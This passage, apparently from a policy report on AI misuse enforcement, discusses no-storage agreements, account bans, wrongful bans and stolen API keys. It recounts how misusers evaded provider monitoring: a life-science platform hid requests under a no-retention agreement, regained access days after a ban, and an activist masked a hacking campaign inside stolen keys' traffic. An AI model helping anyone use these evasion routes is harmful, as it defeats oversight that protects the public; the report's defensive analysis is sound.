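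Some business customers have agreements under which the service stores none of their requests. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want this, but it rules out any monitoring that relies on earlier requests. The platform for life scientists used such an agreement to hide what its users were asking. A developer could limit these agreements to customers it has checked, and require them to run their own monitoring and report misuse. Neither condition would have helped if the customer itself was dishonest.

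### When to close an account

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after finding them through automated safeguards and investigations. This shows that account-level enforcement is practical, but not how many misusers the company missed, how many banned users came back or how many bans were mistakes.

Bans can fail quickly. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the life scientists' platform in May 2026, and the operator had access again within days. Identity checks would make returning harder, but they would also turn away some honest users. The investigation still had lasting benefits, because Anthropic warned other AI companies and worked with partners to take down the relay networks that had carried the traffic. The investigation began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, so in this case a refusal was useful mainly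 for detecting misuse.

A wrongful ban harms an honest person much more than a wrongful refusal, because they may lose saved work and the software they have built on the service rather than a single answer. A ban should therefore require stronger evidence. A service could watch a suspicious group of requests more closely, pause the session if the agent commits to something harmful, and close the account only after a person has reviewed the evidence. The user should be able to appeal, as with a rejected application for verified access.

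The account holder may also be a victim. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign with stolen API keys, which are codes that let software use a customer's account, so the activist's requests were mixed with the rightful owners' traffic. A monitor that keeps one history per account would attribute the attack to the customer. A ban would then cut off the customer while the activist moved to the next stolen key. In such a case, the service should cancel the key, tell its owner about the theft and leave the account open.
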